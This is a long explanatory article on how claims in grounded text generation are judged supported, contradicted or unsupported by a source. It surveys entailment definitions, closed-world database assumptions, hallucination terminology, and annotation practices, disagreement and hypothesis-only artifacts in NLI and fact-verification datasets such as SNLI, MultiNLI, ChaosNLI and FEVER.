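# Unsupported and Contradicted Claims: How Language Models Are Taught and Tested on the Difference

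## Three possible verdicts on a claim

Language models often write text that is supposed to be based on a source, such as a summary of a news article, an answer drawn from retrieved web pages, or a description of a business written from its database entry. Researchers call this grounded generation. To check the text, they split it into claims, each a single checkable statement (usually a sentence or part of one), and compare each claim with the source. The source either establishes the claim, establishes that it is false, or does neither.

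The last two outcomes are both failures, but an editor has to handle them differently. Suppose a summary gives a date for an event. If the article gives a different date, the editor can use it to correct the summary. If the article gives no date, the editor can't use it to check the summary's date, which may be correct.

### The definitions

Write *E* for the source, also called the evidence, and *c* for the claim. Then:

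- *c* is supported if *E* entails *c*;
- *c* is contradicted if *E* entails not-*c*;
- *c* is unsupported if *E* entails neither *c* nor not-*c*.

*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025), a paper on inference about clinical trials, explains entailment in terms of possible worlds. A source entails a claim when the claim is true in every world where the source is true. It contradicts the claim when the claim is false in all of those worlds. If the claim is true in some of them and false in others, the source leaves the matter open.

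The three verdicts also have other names. In natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling pairs of texts, the source is the premise, the claim is the hypothesis, and the labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. Fact-verification datasets usually use "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Many papers also use "unsupported" for every claim the source fails to establish, including contradicted ones. "Not supported" is a clearer name for that wider class.

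Suppose a restaurant's record has two entries, "closes 22:00" and "WiFi: null", where null marks an empty field. The record contradicts the claim "closes at 21:00", provided the field gives the only closing time for the day in question. "Has WiFi" and "has no WiFi" are both unsupported, because restaurants with and without WiFi could both have this record. A reader can tell the two verdicts apart by checking the claim's negation, which is supported if the claim is contradicted and unsupported if the claim is unsupported.

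The definitions assume that the source is consistent. If one customer review in the source mentions fast WiFi and another complains that there is none, no possible world fits both, so every claim counts as both supported and contradicted under these definitions. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence", for cases where passages support and refute the same point and nothing resolves the conflict.

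### Strict and loose readings

The claim "is open at 21:30" is harder to classify. The record gives a closing time but no opening time, so it would also fit a place that opens at 21:45 and closes fifteen minutes later. Strictly, the claim is unsupported, though hardly any reader would judge it that way.

Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, give the strict version of the labels: given the premise, the hypothesis must be true, must be false, or can be either. Annotators have mostly used a looser standard. In the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2005, a text entails a hypothesis if a person with ordinary background knowledge would infer from the text that the hypothesis is "most likely true". The quoted wording comes from *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, the overview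 of the 2008 round by Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues.

*Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) counts two sentences as contradictory when they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". It rejects the stricter logical standard, under which no possible world makes both sentences true, as too narrow to be useful. Its example pairs a sentence in which Sally sold a boat to John with one in which John sold a boat to Sally. Both could be true, but a reader who sees them together will suspect that one is wrong. The organisers of RTE-4 in 2008 based their instructions on contradiction on guidelines by de Marneffe and Manning, as the *RTE-4 Guidelines for Participants* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledges.

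There is a case for accepting inferences that depend on what words mean rather than on logical form, because a checker that refused them all would approve almost nothing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that even "Tom is thin, so Tom is not overweight" is such an inference. The same paper calls the fully descriptive approach "entailment by democracy" and finds it reasonable for studying how entailment functions in everyday language.

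Loosening the standard shrinks the unsupported class, since probable claims become supported and improbable ones become contradicted. It also blurs the boundaries between the classes, because nobody has fixed how probable is probable enough. A claim can also be probable for reasons unrelated to the record. For example, if nine restaurants in ten have WiFi, then "has WiFi" is quite likely true of this one. The RTE definition guards against this by requiring the inference to rest on the content of the text. In one pair from the 2008 test set, the text describes a tornado that killed four people at an Iowa boy scout camp where dozens of scouts had gathered, and the hypothesis is that it killed four boy scouts. A reader may well think so, but the official label is "unknown".

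### What a missing entry means

Entailment alone does not settle whether the empty WiFi field means "no" or "unknown", so someone has to decide. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, described the two policies under the names still used today. Under the open-world assumption, only what follows from the database counts as known, and everything else is unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, a positive claim counts as false if it cannot be proved from the database.

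Reiter uses airline timetables as an example of a closed world. If no entry has Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, a traveller rightly concludes that it doesn't. Reiter also gives a toy database with four teachers and three students, in which four entries record who teaches whom. Two of the teachers have no entry linking them to student B, so by common sense those two don't teach B. On the open-world reading, a query for teachers who don't teach B returns nobody, because the database holds no negative facts to show that any teacher doesn't. Recording those facts for every teacher and student would take eight more entries, twice the number of positive ones, and the imbalance gets much worse in larger domains, so databases leave negative facts out.

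Formally, the closed-world assumption adds to the database the negation of every simple positive fact that the database does not prove. Every simple fact is then either proved or denied, so none receives the unsupported verdict. Reiter noted that this policy presumes total knowledge of the domain. It can also produce a contradiction. Suppose a record contains only "closed on Monday or Tuesday". It proves neither "closed on Monday" nor "closed on Tuesday", so the closed-world rule denies both, and the two denials together contradict the record.

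For the restaurant, the choice of policy changes almost everything:

| Claim | Strict, open-world | Loose, open-world | Strict, closed-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| "closes at 21:00" | contradicted | contradicted | contradicted |
| "has WiFi" | unsupported | unsupported | contradicted |
| "has no WiFi" | unsupported | unsupported | supported |
| "is open at 21:30" | unsupported | supported | contradicted |

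The last row contains all three verdicts. Its closed-world entry follows from applying the rule mechanically, though it looks absurd. The record does not prove that the restaurant is open at 21:30, so the rule counts it as closed.

Ordinary prose should be read as open-world, because no journalist lists everything that did not happen. Records are less clear-cut, and one record may need both open-world and closed-world readings. A menu, for example, normally lists every dish but gives little information about suppliers. The sensible way to interpret a null field is to check how the rest of the data expresses "no". Restaurant data in *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mostly use an explicit "False" or "No", so *RAGTruth* treats a model's "no WiFi" as baseless when it rests on a null.

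### A verdict is not a truth value

These verdicts describe how a claim relates to a source, not whether the claim is true. If the restaurant moved its closing time to 21:00 last month and nobody updated the record, "closes at 21:00" is contradicted by the record but true. The restaurant either has WiFi or doesn't, so exactly one of the two unsupported claims about WiFi is true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a similar example in which the text supplied to a model dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the source. Faithfulness usually means agreement with the source, and factuality means agreement with the world, though some researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

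How often unsupported claims are true depends on who wrote them. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators examine one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by journalists and some by the neural summarizers of the time. Some of the information they added to the articles was accurate. For example, one system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article gave no year. But over 90 percent of the material from outside the articles was wrong.

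Those summarizers are long obsolete, and a recent audit shows a very different pattern. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) presents an encyclopedia that language models wrote from memory and checks 20,092 of its claims against Wikipedia and selected web pages. As the encyclopedia branches out to more obscure subjects, the share of claims found true drops from 94 to 56 percent. Under a three-way label, the share found false stays below 2 percent throughout, and nearly all the growth is in claims that the checkers could not verify. A two-way label would combine these groups into a single failure rate that rises from 6 to 44 percent, which most readers would take for a collapse in accuracy.

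The paper concludes that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects, which is a stronger claim than its data support. The audit shows that proven errors stay rare, but unverifiable claims may also be false, and obscure subjects are where one would expect a model to guess. The error rate among the unverifiable claims remains unknown.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

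Much of the literature calls these failures hallucinations and divides them into intrinsic and extrinsic. In the most common usage, these terms match two of the three verdicts. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call output an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the source and an extrinsic one if the source can neither support nor contradict it. In one of their examples, the input gives a hotel's name and a moderate price range. A sentence that puts the hotel in a high price range is an intrinsic hallucination, and one that places it in San Diego is extrinsic. Badathala, Saxena and Bhattacharyya, in *NLI to the Rescue*, run an NLI model on a document and its summary, then classify contradiction as intrinsic hallucination, neutral as extrinsic hallucination and entailment as no hallucination.

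Other papers, both earlier and later, have used "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. Maynez and colleagues, whose annotated summaries Badathala and colleagues used to test their method, sorted hallucinations by where the material came from. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse terms and concepts found in the document, and extrinsic ones add material from outside it. One of their intrinsic examples is a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". They object that the article does not confirm this, which describes an unsupported claim.

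*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for hallucination in large language models, redefined the terms again. To include answers that a model gives without a source document, it made "extrinsic" mean inconsistent with the training data. It also widened "intrinsic" to cover anything inconsistent with the input, whether the input contradicts it or merely fails to support it. Under this scheme, a model whose training data stop in 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics.

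So "has WiFi", written from the restaurant's record, is an extrinsic hallucination for Ji and colleagues and an intrinsic one for Bang and colleagues, although Ji co-authored both papers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows Bang and colleagues' newer usage and classifies the whole RAGTruth corpus as intrinsic, including its baseless additions. Readers who see a rate of "intrinsic hallucination" need to find out which definition was used.

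### The 2008 task and what two labels hide

The early RTE challenges asked only whether the text entailed the hypothesis. A pilot in 2007 tried three answers, and in 2008 the main task of the fourth challenge (RTE-4) was to choose between "entailment", "contradiction" and "unknown". NIST's *TAC 2008 Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) Track* says the purpose was to distinguish a hypothesis that the text leaves unknown from one that the text shows to be false. SNLI, a large crowdsourced dataset from 2015, has the same three-way division, with "neutral" in place of "unknown".

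RTE-4 had 1,000 pairs: 50 percent entailment, 35 percent unknown and 15 percent contradiction. Three annotators judged each pair, and the organisers discarded the pairs on which the annotators disagreed. Often one annotator had overlooked a detail that made the hypothesis more specific than the text. In other cases they disagreed about whether the text contradicted the hypothesis or merely gave too little information to decide it. The published test set therefore has fewer disputable cases of both kinds than the material it came from.

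The organisers also scored every entry on the old two-way scale, which combined "contradiction" and "unknown" into "no entailment", so confusing the two did not lower a system's score. A system that recognised every entailment and called everything else a contradiction would have 100 percent accuracy on the two-way scale but 65 percent on the three-way scale, because it would get every unknown pair wrong. The actual systems' average three-way accuracy was just under 51 percent, about what a program would get by answering "entailment" every time, and the best reached 68.5 percent.

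De Marneffe and colleagues offered an explanation for why the finer distinction is hard. In one of their pairs, police defuse some rockets while about 100 people are working inside the plant, and the hypothesis is that 100 people were injured. It is easy to see that the text does not entail this, since it mentions no injuries. To see the contradiction, a reader has to infer that the defused rockets didn't explode and so hurt nobody. Contradictions were also scarce. De Marneffe and colleagues counted 72 in the 800 test pairs of the 2007 challenge, so a system could ignore them and lose little.

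### Measuring agreement with the right answer

Accuracy is a poor measure when one verdict is rare, and most studies of checkers report other figures. For a verdict such as "contradicted", precision is the share of flagged claims that really are contradicted, and recall is the share of contradicted claims that the checker flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. For checkers that return a score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen claim that is not supported. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement among several annotators exceeds chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for full agreement. Cohen's kappa does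 the same for two annotators.

Each of these figures can be computed on two labels or on three, and an average over three can still mislead. Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, built a Hebrew NLI benchmark on which two human annotators agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.763. The model gpt-5.4-mini reached a macro-F1 (the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels) of 0.728 against the benchmark's labels, but its agreement with them on contradiction alone was 0.457.

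## How NLI datasets define and collect the neutral label

NLI models learned what "neutral" means largely from two datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, which together contain about a million sentence pairs. In both, crowdworkers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label chosen in advance.

### A sentence for each label

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset built from photo captions. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three alternatives: one that was definitely a true description of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false.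 The original caption became the premise, and the new ones became its entailed, neutral and contradictory hypotheses. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs. The labels are almost equally common because every worker had to write all three alternatives.

When annotators write hypotheses to fit an assigned label, they leave cues in the wording that can reveal the label. Because the premise and hypothesis are both captions for one photo, the labels depend on the assumption that both captions describe the same scene.

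Bowman and colleagues then sent about a tenth of the pairs, including all those reserved for tuning and testing models, to four more workers each. These workers chose a label for the finished pair. Any label with at least three of the five votes, counting the writer's own, became the "gold" label. The gold label matched the writer's for 91.2 percent of the pairs and differed for 6.8 percent. The remaining 2 percent had no majority, so Bowman and colleagues marked them "-" and left them out of both training and testing. Five votes on three labels lack a majority only when they split two, two and one, so each discarded pair received all three labels at least once.

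Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, followed much the same procedure for MultiNLI. The premises of its 433,000 pairs come from ten kinds of text, including fiction, travel guides, government reports and telephone conversations. For each premise, workers wrote one sentence that was "definitely correct" about the situation it described, one that "might be correct" and one that was "definitely incorrect". When other workers labelled the development and test pairs, 1.8 percent had no majority label, and Williams and colleagues advised against using those pairs in standard evaluations. *Lost in Inference* (2024) also excludes them when evaluating large language models on MultiNLI.

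Discarding disputed pairs cleans up the test sets far more than the training data. Nobody relabelled MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, and only about 37,000 of SNLI's 550,152 training pairs went to a second group of workers. For the rest, the label is the one the writer was aiming for. If those pairs resemble the relabelled ones, a vote would not have confirmed about one SNLI training label in eleven.

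### What annotators think neutral means

Annotators who label finished pairs have used other definitions of neutral. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, told annotators to choose neutral when a statement is neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect. The annotators for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) chose it when the premise "does not provide enough information" to decide.

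These definitions give the same label in easy cases but different labels in others. Taken literally, "might be correct" also fits a sentence that is definitely correct. Defining neutral as "neither" makes it a leftover category that can include irrelevant sentences as well as open questions. Only the 2026 wording describes the unsupported verdict directly, because it is about what the premise provides.

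Researchers' summaries of the labels can be even looser. Bowman and colleagues refer to neutral at one point as "semantic independence". *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes neutral as premise and hypothesis being "unrelated", and contradiction as the hypothesis not following from the premise. Under these definitions, "has WiFi" would contradict a restaurant record with an empty WiFi field, because the claim is related to the record but doesn't follow from it.

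A neutral vote can also mean either that the annotator is sure the premise leaves the matter open or that they are unsure what to answer. Nie and colleagues told uncertain annotators to pick the best category, so their data can't separate the two. The 2026 annotators also gave a one-sentence reason and a confidence score from 1 to 6, which should help distinguish the two cases. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) offers some evidence that annotators use neutral in both ways. It used a language model to write profiles of individual annotators, and one profile describes a person who falls back on neutral whenever the meaning is ambiguous, information is missing or the sentences are unrelated.

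### Agreement on neutral

Annotators agreed less on neutral than on the other two labels in both SNLI and AmbiEnt. In SNLI's relabelled pairs, Fleiss' kappa was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. AmbiEnt, introduced in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), has 1,645 pairs, about a third of them ambiguous, and allows a pair to carry several labels at once. Four of the researchers annotated the same 50 pairs, and their kappa on whether each label applied was 0.65 for entailment, 0.62 for contradiction and 0.44 for neutral. The ranking is more informative than the exact values, because 50 pairs is a small sample and the task was harder than SNLI's.

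Five votes are too few to show whether a split reflects chance or a real difference of opinion. Nie and colleagues therefore collected 100 new labels each for 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MultiNLI pairs on which only three of the original five votes had agreed. They screened annotators with easy pairs, then mixed in pairs with near-unanimous answers during the task and blocked anyone whose accuracy on those fell below 75 percent. In the resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, the majority label changed for 25 percent of the SNLI pairs and 32 percent of the MultiNLI pairs. In one pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the first five votes were for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones were for neutral. In another, a person glides with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. The 100 new votes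 split evenly between entailment and neutral.

Nie and colleagues also showed 200 pairs from each set to a second panel, again collecting 100 labels per pair. The two large panels' majority labels matched on 94 percent of the SNLI pairs and 86 percent of the MultiNLI pairs. The second panel's majority matched the original five-vote label on only 78 percent of the SNLI pairs and 66 percent of the MultiNLI pairs. For contested pairs, the standard gold label is therefore a poor estimate of what most people would choose. More votes improve the estimate, but Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had already shown in 2019 that disagreement persists with more annotators, as *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) recounts.

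Nighojkar and colleagues cite ChaosNLI as showing that most low-agreement pairs are neutral, but its counts don't fully support this. By the original votes, neutral was the most common label among the selected pairs but not a majority, at about 45 percent in both datasets. With 100 votes per pair, its share rose to 54 percent for SNLI but fell to 36 percent for MultiNLI, where entailment became more common.

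Annotators disagree mostly about where neutral ends, and much less often about whether a claim is true or false. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) examined the 604 MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI on which no label reached 60 votes, and listed every label with at least 20. Neutral was listed for 572 pairs, while entailment and contradiction were listed together for only 108.

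High agreement can be misleading too. Jiang and de Marneffe read 510 contested MultiNLI pairs and sorted the apparent causes of disagreement into ten categories, one of which covers hypotheses that add a small detail. One premise gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the hypothesis repeats the figure and adds "said the report". The premise mentions no report, yet 97 of 100 annotators chose entailment. When another hypothesis added that windsurfing equipment was for hire "all year round", only 7 did. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that readers overlook additions that are not the main point of the sentence. They note that a summary that invented such a report would be inaccurate. A checker trained on these votes might well approve that summary.

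### True and conflicting neutral

Nighojkar and colleagues argue that the neutral label covers both true neutrals, where an annotator finds no strong enough reason for either entailment or contradiction, and conflicting neutrals, where the annotator finds strong reasons for both. Their example of the second is an SNLI pair about people embracing, where the answer depends on which way they are facing. In a conventional embrace they face in opposite directions, but if one holds the other from behind, they face the same way. The original annotators disagreed so much that the pair received a "-" instead of a label.

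Someone checking a claim could use this distinction to decide whether to look for another source (after a true neutral) or go back to the same source and work out what it means (after a conflicting neutral).

The embrace is an imperfect example because the premise may simply leave open how the two people are standing, which would make the claim unsupported in the ordinary way, like a claim about the restaurant's WiFi. A pair from AmbiEnt fits the definition better. In the premise, it is March and a couple plan to schedule their wedding for "next December". The hypothesis is that they plan it for next year. If "next December" means December of next year, the premise entails the hypothesis, and if it means the coming December, the premise contradicts it. Of nine crowdworkers, three chose entailment, two neutral and four contradiction. When the premise was rewritten to specify one meaning or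 the other, all nine agreed on the label for each version.

Nighojkar and colleagues had no record of annotators' reasons, so they inferred the type of neutral from the spread of votes, treating high-agreement neutrals as true and low-agreement ones as conflicting. This is a rough substitute, because a pair with three votes for neutral and two for entailment would count as conflicting even though no one chose contradiction. Jiang and de Marneffe's counts suggest that such one-sided splits are much more common than real conflicts between entailment and contradiction. Votes also record only what different people chose, while the definition concerns the reasons that one person sees.

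To test whether models could learn the distinction, Nighojkar and colleagues trained five small language models on four-way label schemes. One scheme split neutral into a high-agreement and a low-agreement class, another split entailment this way, and a third split contradiction. The last kept the usual labels for high-agreement pairs and put all the rest into a single "disagreement" class. The researchers tried cut-offs of 80 and 100 percent for high agreement, and the scheme with the "disagreement" class consistently had the lowest F1. They take this as support for splitting neutral, but splitting entailment or contradiction also beat the "disagreement" class, so the result is better evidence against that class.

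Nighojkar and colleagues also looked for surface differences between conflicting neutrals and true neutrals. In SNLI's development and test sets, conflicting neutrals averaged 118 characters and true neutrals 110, and the conflicting ones were slightly harder to read. In part of another dataset, the true neutrals were longer. They call the differences marginal and inconclusive, and suggest that annotators' reasons would be a better basis for the distinction.

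Some datasets now include annotators' reasons for their labels. For VariErr, four annotators labelled 500 of the MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and explained each choice. Two months later they judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. *EVADE* (2025) describes the purpose of this second round as separating mistakes from legitimate differences. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorts explanations from VariErr and a similar dataset, LiveNLI, into categories, including one for absence of mention, which corresponds closely to true neutral. In its sample explanations for neutral labels, one annotator objects that the context doesn't mention desecration, another that a woman's wholesome looks don't show that she was acting discreetly, and a third that the statement is nonsensical. A nonsensical statement fits neither of Nighojkar and colleagues' types.

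### Alternatives to a single label

Some researchers have kept the three labels and added a fourth for disputed pairs. Zhang (2021), in *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding*, built an ensemble that simulates several annotators to find pairs that people disagree on. Jiang and de Marneffe trained a single model with a "Complicated" class, and its F1 was 62 on that class, compared with 68 to 76 on the ordinary labels. Users of such a system know that a person should check the claim, but not what to look for. For example, the system might flag both the wedding claim and the claim that the restaurant is open at 21:30 as complicated, although the first requires someone to clarify the source and the second requires someone to choose between the strict and loose readings.

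Jiang and de Marneffe preferred to let a model assign several labels to a pair. The restaurant claim would be labeled "supported or unsupported" and the wedding claim "supported or contradicted". This is the most practical of the alternatives for deciding whether a claim is unsupported. A strict editor can hold back every claim whose labels include "unsupported", while a lenient one can let through those also labeled "supported". But Jiang and de Marneffe's model predicted the exact set of labels for only 46 percent of the pairs with two labels and 11 percent of those with three. On AmbiEnt, the best of the fine-tuned classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested in 2023 predicted the exact set for 44 percent of pairs.

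Even a correct set of labels doesn't show why annotators disagreed. In one of Jiang and de Marneffe's examples, a speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods. For the hypothesis that Sir James thinks it absurd, 63 annotators chose entailment and 35 chose neutral. The sentences are clear enough, but it is uncertain what the nod shows. In another pair, the hypothesis itself is ambiguous, and the label depends on whether it refers to the time before or after a product's release.

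In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (2019), Chen, Jiang and colleagues asked annotators to use a slider to rate how likely a hypothesis was, given the premise. They collected ratings for 61,597 SNLI pairs and averaged two for each pair, or three if the first two were far apart. The resulting dataset, UNLI, shows that SNLI's neutral label covers both very likely and very unlikely hypotheses. For example, SNLI has five neutral hypotheses for a premise about a man singing into a microphone. Their average ratings included 95 percent for the claim that he performs a song, 84 percent that he is on stage, 14 percent that he is in a bar, and 0.6 percent that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium.

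Nighojkar and colleagues object that UNLI contains only the averages. A score near the middle might come from annotators who all chose the middle or who chose opposite ends. The third rating makes an exact midpoint from opposite extremes unlikely, but an average of one third or two thirds can still come from a complete split. They also point out that scores for neutral pairs span the whole scale and cluster near zero, and they suspect that annotators didn't know where neutral belonged. The anthem example suggests that the annotators may not have been confused, since someone estimating a probability should give an improbable claim a low one. Other scores are harder to defend. In one pair, the premise describes a woman sitting on a ledge, and the hypothesis is that a man sits on a ledge. Four of the five SNLI votes were for contradiction, but the UNLI score is 0.88.

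A more basic flaw is that the scale doesn't distinguish claims the source supports from claims that are likely anyway. "Has WiFi" can score 0.9 merely because most restaurants have it, and a claim that the source itself makes 90 percent likely gets the same score. No threshold can separate the two, so identifying unsupported claims requires another test.

The most recent proposal is to deal with ambiguity before judging the claim. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) describes a system that would detect an ambiguous pair, classify the type of ambiguity, rewrite the pair once for each reading and then label every version. The user would receive a verdict for each reading, such as "supported if 'next December' means December of next year, and contradicted otherwise". This is a position paper without experiments, and Jayaweera and Dorr acknowledge that no existing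 dataset labels pairs by type of ambiguity.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the rewriting step. Agreement among crowdworkers on ambiguous AmbiEnt pairs was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.12, but it rose to 0.67 on the rewritten versions. However, experts had already identified these pairs as ambiguous. In the main part of Jiang and de Marneffe's MultiNLI sample, the most common source of disagreement was inference from what is merely likely, as with Sir James's nod, which by itself accounted for 29 percent of the pairs. Jayaweera and Dorr count this as ambiguity too, but rewording the premise can't settle whether Sir James agreed. It also wouldn't help with the restaurant at 21:30, where everyone understands the record but people disagree about how much to infer from it.

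Detecting ambiguity in real text also produces many false alarms. Liu and colleagues ran a multi-label model on 200 political claims. They paired each claim with paraphrases of it and flagged the claim if the model gave any pair more than one label. The method caught 89 percent of the claims that fact-checkers had described as ambiguous. Only 12 percent of the claims it flagged were ones the fact-checkers had described that way, although Liu and colleagues found that many of the others contained ambiguities the fact-checkers had not mentioned.

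## Guessing the label from the claim alone

The cues that crowdworkers left in the wording of SNLI and MultiNLI hypotheses are examples of annotation artifacts, which are patterns in a dataset that help predict the label. To measure how well the wording predicts the label, researchers train a classifier on the hypotheses and labels without the premises. This hypothesis-only baseline can't check a hypothesis against its premise, so if it still does better than always guessing the most common label, the hypotheses alone must contain clues.

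Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran this test with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses the words and word pairs in a sentence but ignores their order. It labelled 67.0 percent of the SNLI test set correctly. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9 percent on the test set drawn from the same kinds of text as the training data and 52.3 percent on the test set drawn from other kinds. Always choosing the most common label scores about 35 percent on all three test sets.

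### The clues for each label

To find the words that gave the labels away, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

PMI is zero when a word appears with a label as often as chance predicts, and positive when it appears more often. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found in *HypoNLI* that 91 percent of the SNLI training hypotheses containing "vacation" are neutral. About a third of all hypotheses are neutral, so the PMI is log(0.91/0.33), or about 1 with natural logarithms. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before calculating PMI so that rare words wouldn't dominate the list.

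A worker writing a neutral hypothesis needs something plausible that the premise leaves open, and a quick way to get it is to add a detail to the premise. The words most typical of neutral hypotheses fit this strategy, including modifiers such as "tall", "sad" and "popular", and superlatives such as "first", "favorite" and "most". Workers also added causes and purposes. "Because" appears in 4.1 percent of MultiNLI's neutral hypotheses, and for an SNLI premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker added that she does it to help provide for her family. Additions make sentences longer, and the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60 percent of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral.

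Phrases can predict the label even better than single words. Liu, Zheng and colleagues found that 81 percent of the MultiNLI hypotheses containing "They wanted to" are labeled neutral, as are 94 percent of those containing "said the" after a comma. Most annotators overlooked a similar phrase, "said the report", in the pair about hospital beds, but a model trained on the writers' labels would learn to treat such phrases as a sign of neutral.

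Entailed hypotheses tend to be vaguer than their premises. "Animal" replaces "dog", "instrument" replaces "guitar", and "at least" or "some" replaces an exact number. Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". "Sleeping" is also a strong sign of contradiction, because it rules out almost any activity in a photo. So is "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

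Some of these habits may come from the workers' instructions. SNLI's example of a neutral sentence, in which puppies run "to catch a stick", adds a purpose to the original caption. Its example of an entailed sentence contains both "animals" and "outdoors" and drops the number of dogs. Gururangan and colleagues think these examples primed the workers. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group that saw different examples.

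### Ten datasets compared

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural hypothesis-only model on each of ten datasets. For two of the datasets, crowdworkers wrote hypotheses to fit a label. For five, people labelled existing pairs. The other three were converted from datasets for other tasks. The table gives percent accuracy on the test sets, except for MultiNLI, where it gives accuracy on the matched development set.

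| Dataset | Pairs | Origin | Hypothesis only | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | written to fit a label | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | 425,000 | written to fit a label | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | 150,000 | converted | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | 150,000 | converted | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| JOCI | 30,000 | labelled afterwards | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SciTail | 25,000 | labelled afterwards | 66.6 | 60.0 |
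| SICK | 10,000 | labelled afterwards | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | 10,000 | labelled afterwards | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Add-one RTE | 5,000 | labelled afterwards | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | 3,400 | converted | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The two datasets with hypotheses written to order show by far the largest relative gains. The four datasets at the bottom may also contain clues to the label, but they are the four smallest and may have too few examples for a classifier to learn them. SICK almost certainly contains such clues. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and tested it on SICK, where it reached an AUROC of 0.625 (averaged over the labels), compared with 0.5 for guessing.

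The kind of clue also varies by dataset. In FN+, automatic word substitutions had made many hypotheses ungrammatical, and the premise didn't entail most of those. SPR's hypotheses include claims that a participant in an event was sentient. The model correctly accepted this claim for "Experts" and rejected it for "The campaign", which requires knowledge of the world rather than of the dataset's quirks.

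Such knowledge is useful, but it can't show that a source supports a claim. Poliak and colleagues cite a 2005 definition by Glickman, Dagan and Koppel, under which a premise *p* entails a hypothesis *h* only if it makes *h* more probable, so that P(*h* | *p*) > P(*h*). UNLI's probability ratings lack this test. However common WiFi is, an empty WiFi field doesn't make it any more likely.

### The same fault in fact verification

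*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a fact-verification dataset of 185,445 claims, which annotators produced by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators who didn't know the original sentence then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information" (NEI).

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained the language model BERT on the claims alone. It chose the correct label out of three 61.7 percent of the time. Guessing would score 33.3 percent, and the leading system with access to evidence scored 69.7 percent. Some of BERT's success might have come from facts it had learned from Wikipedia. To check, they trained an older type of network on the claims, first with pretrained word representations and then with random ones, which contain no knowledge of the world. Accuracy was 57.3 percent with the pretrained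 representations and 54.1 percent with the random ones, so most of the clues must be in the wording.

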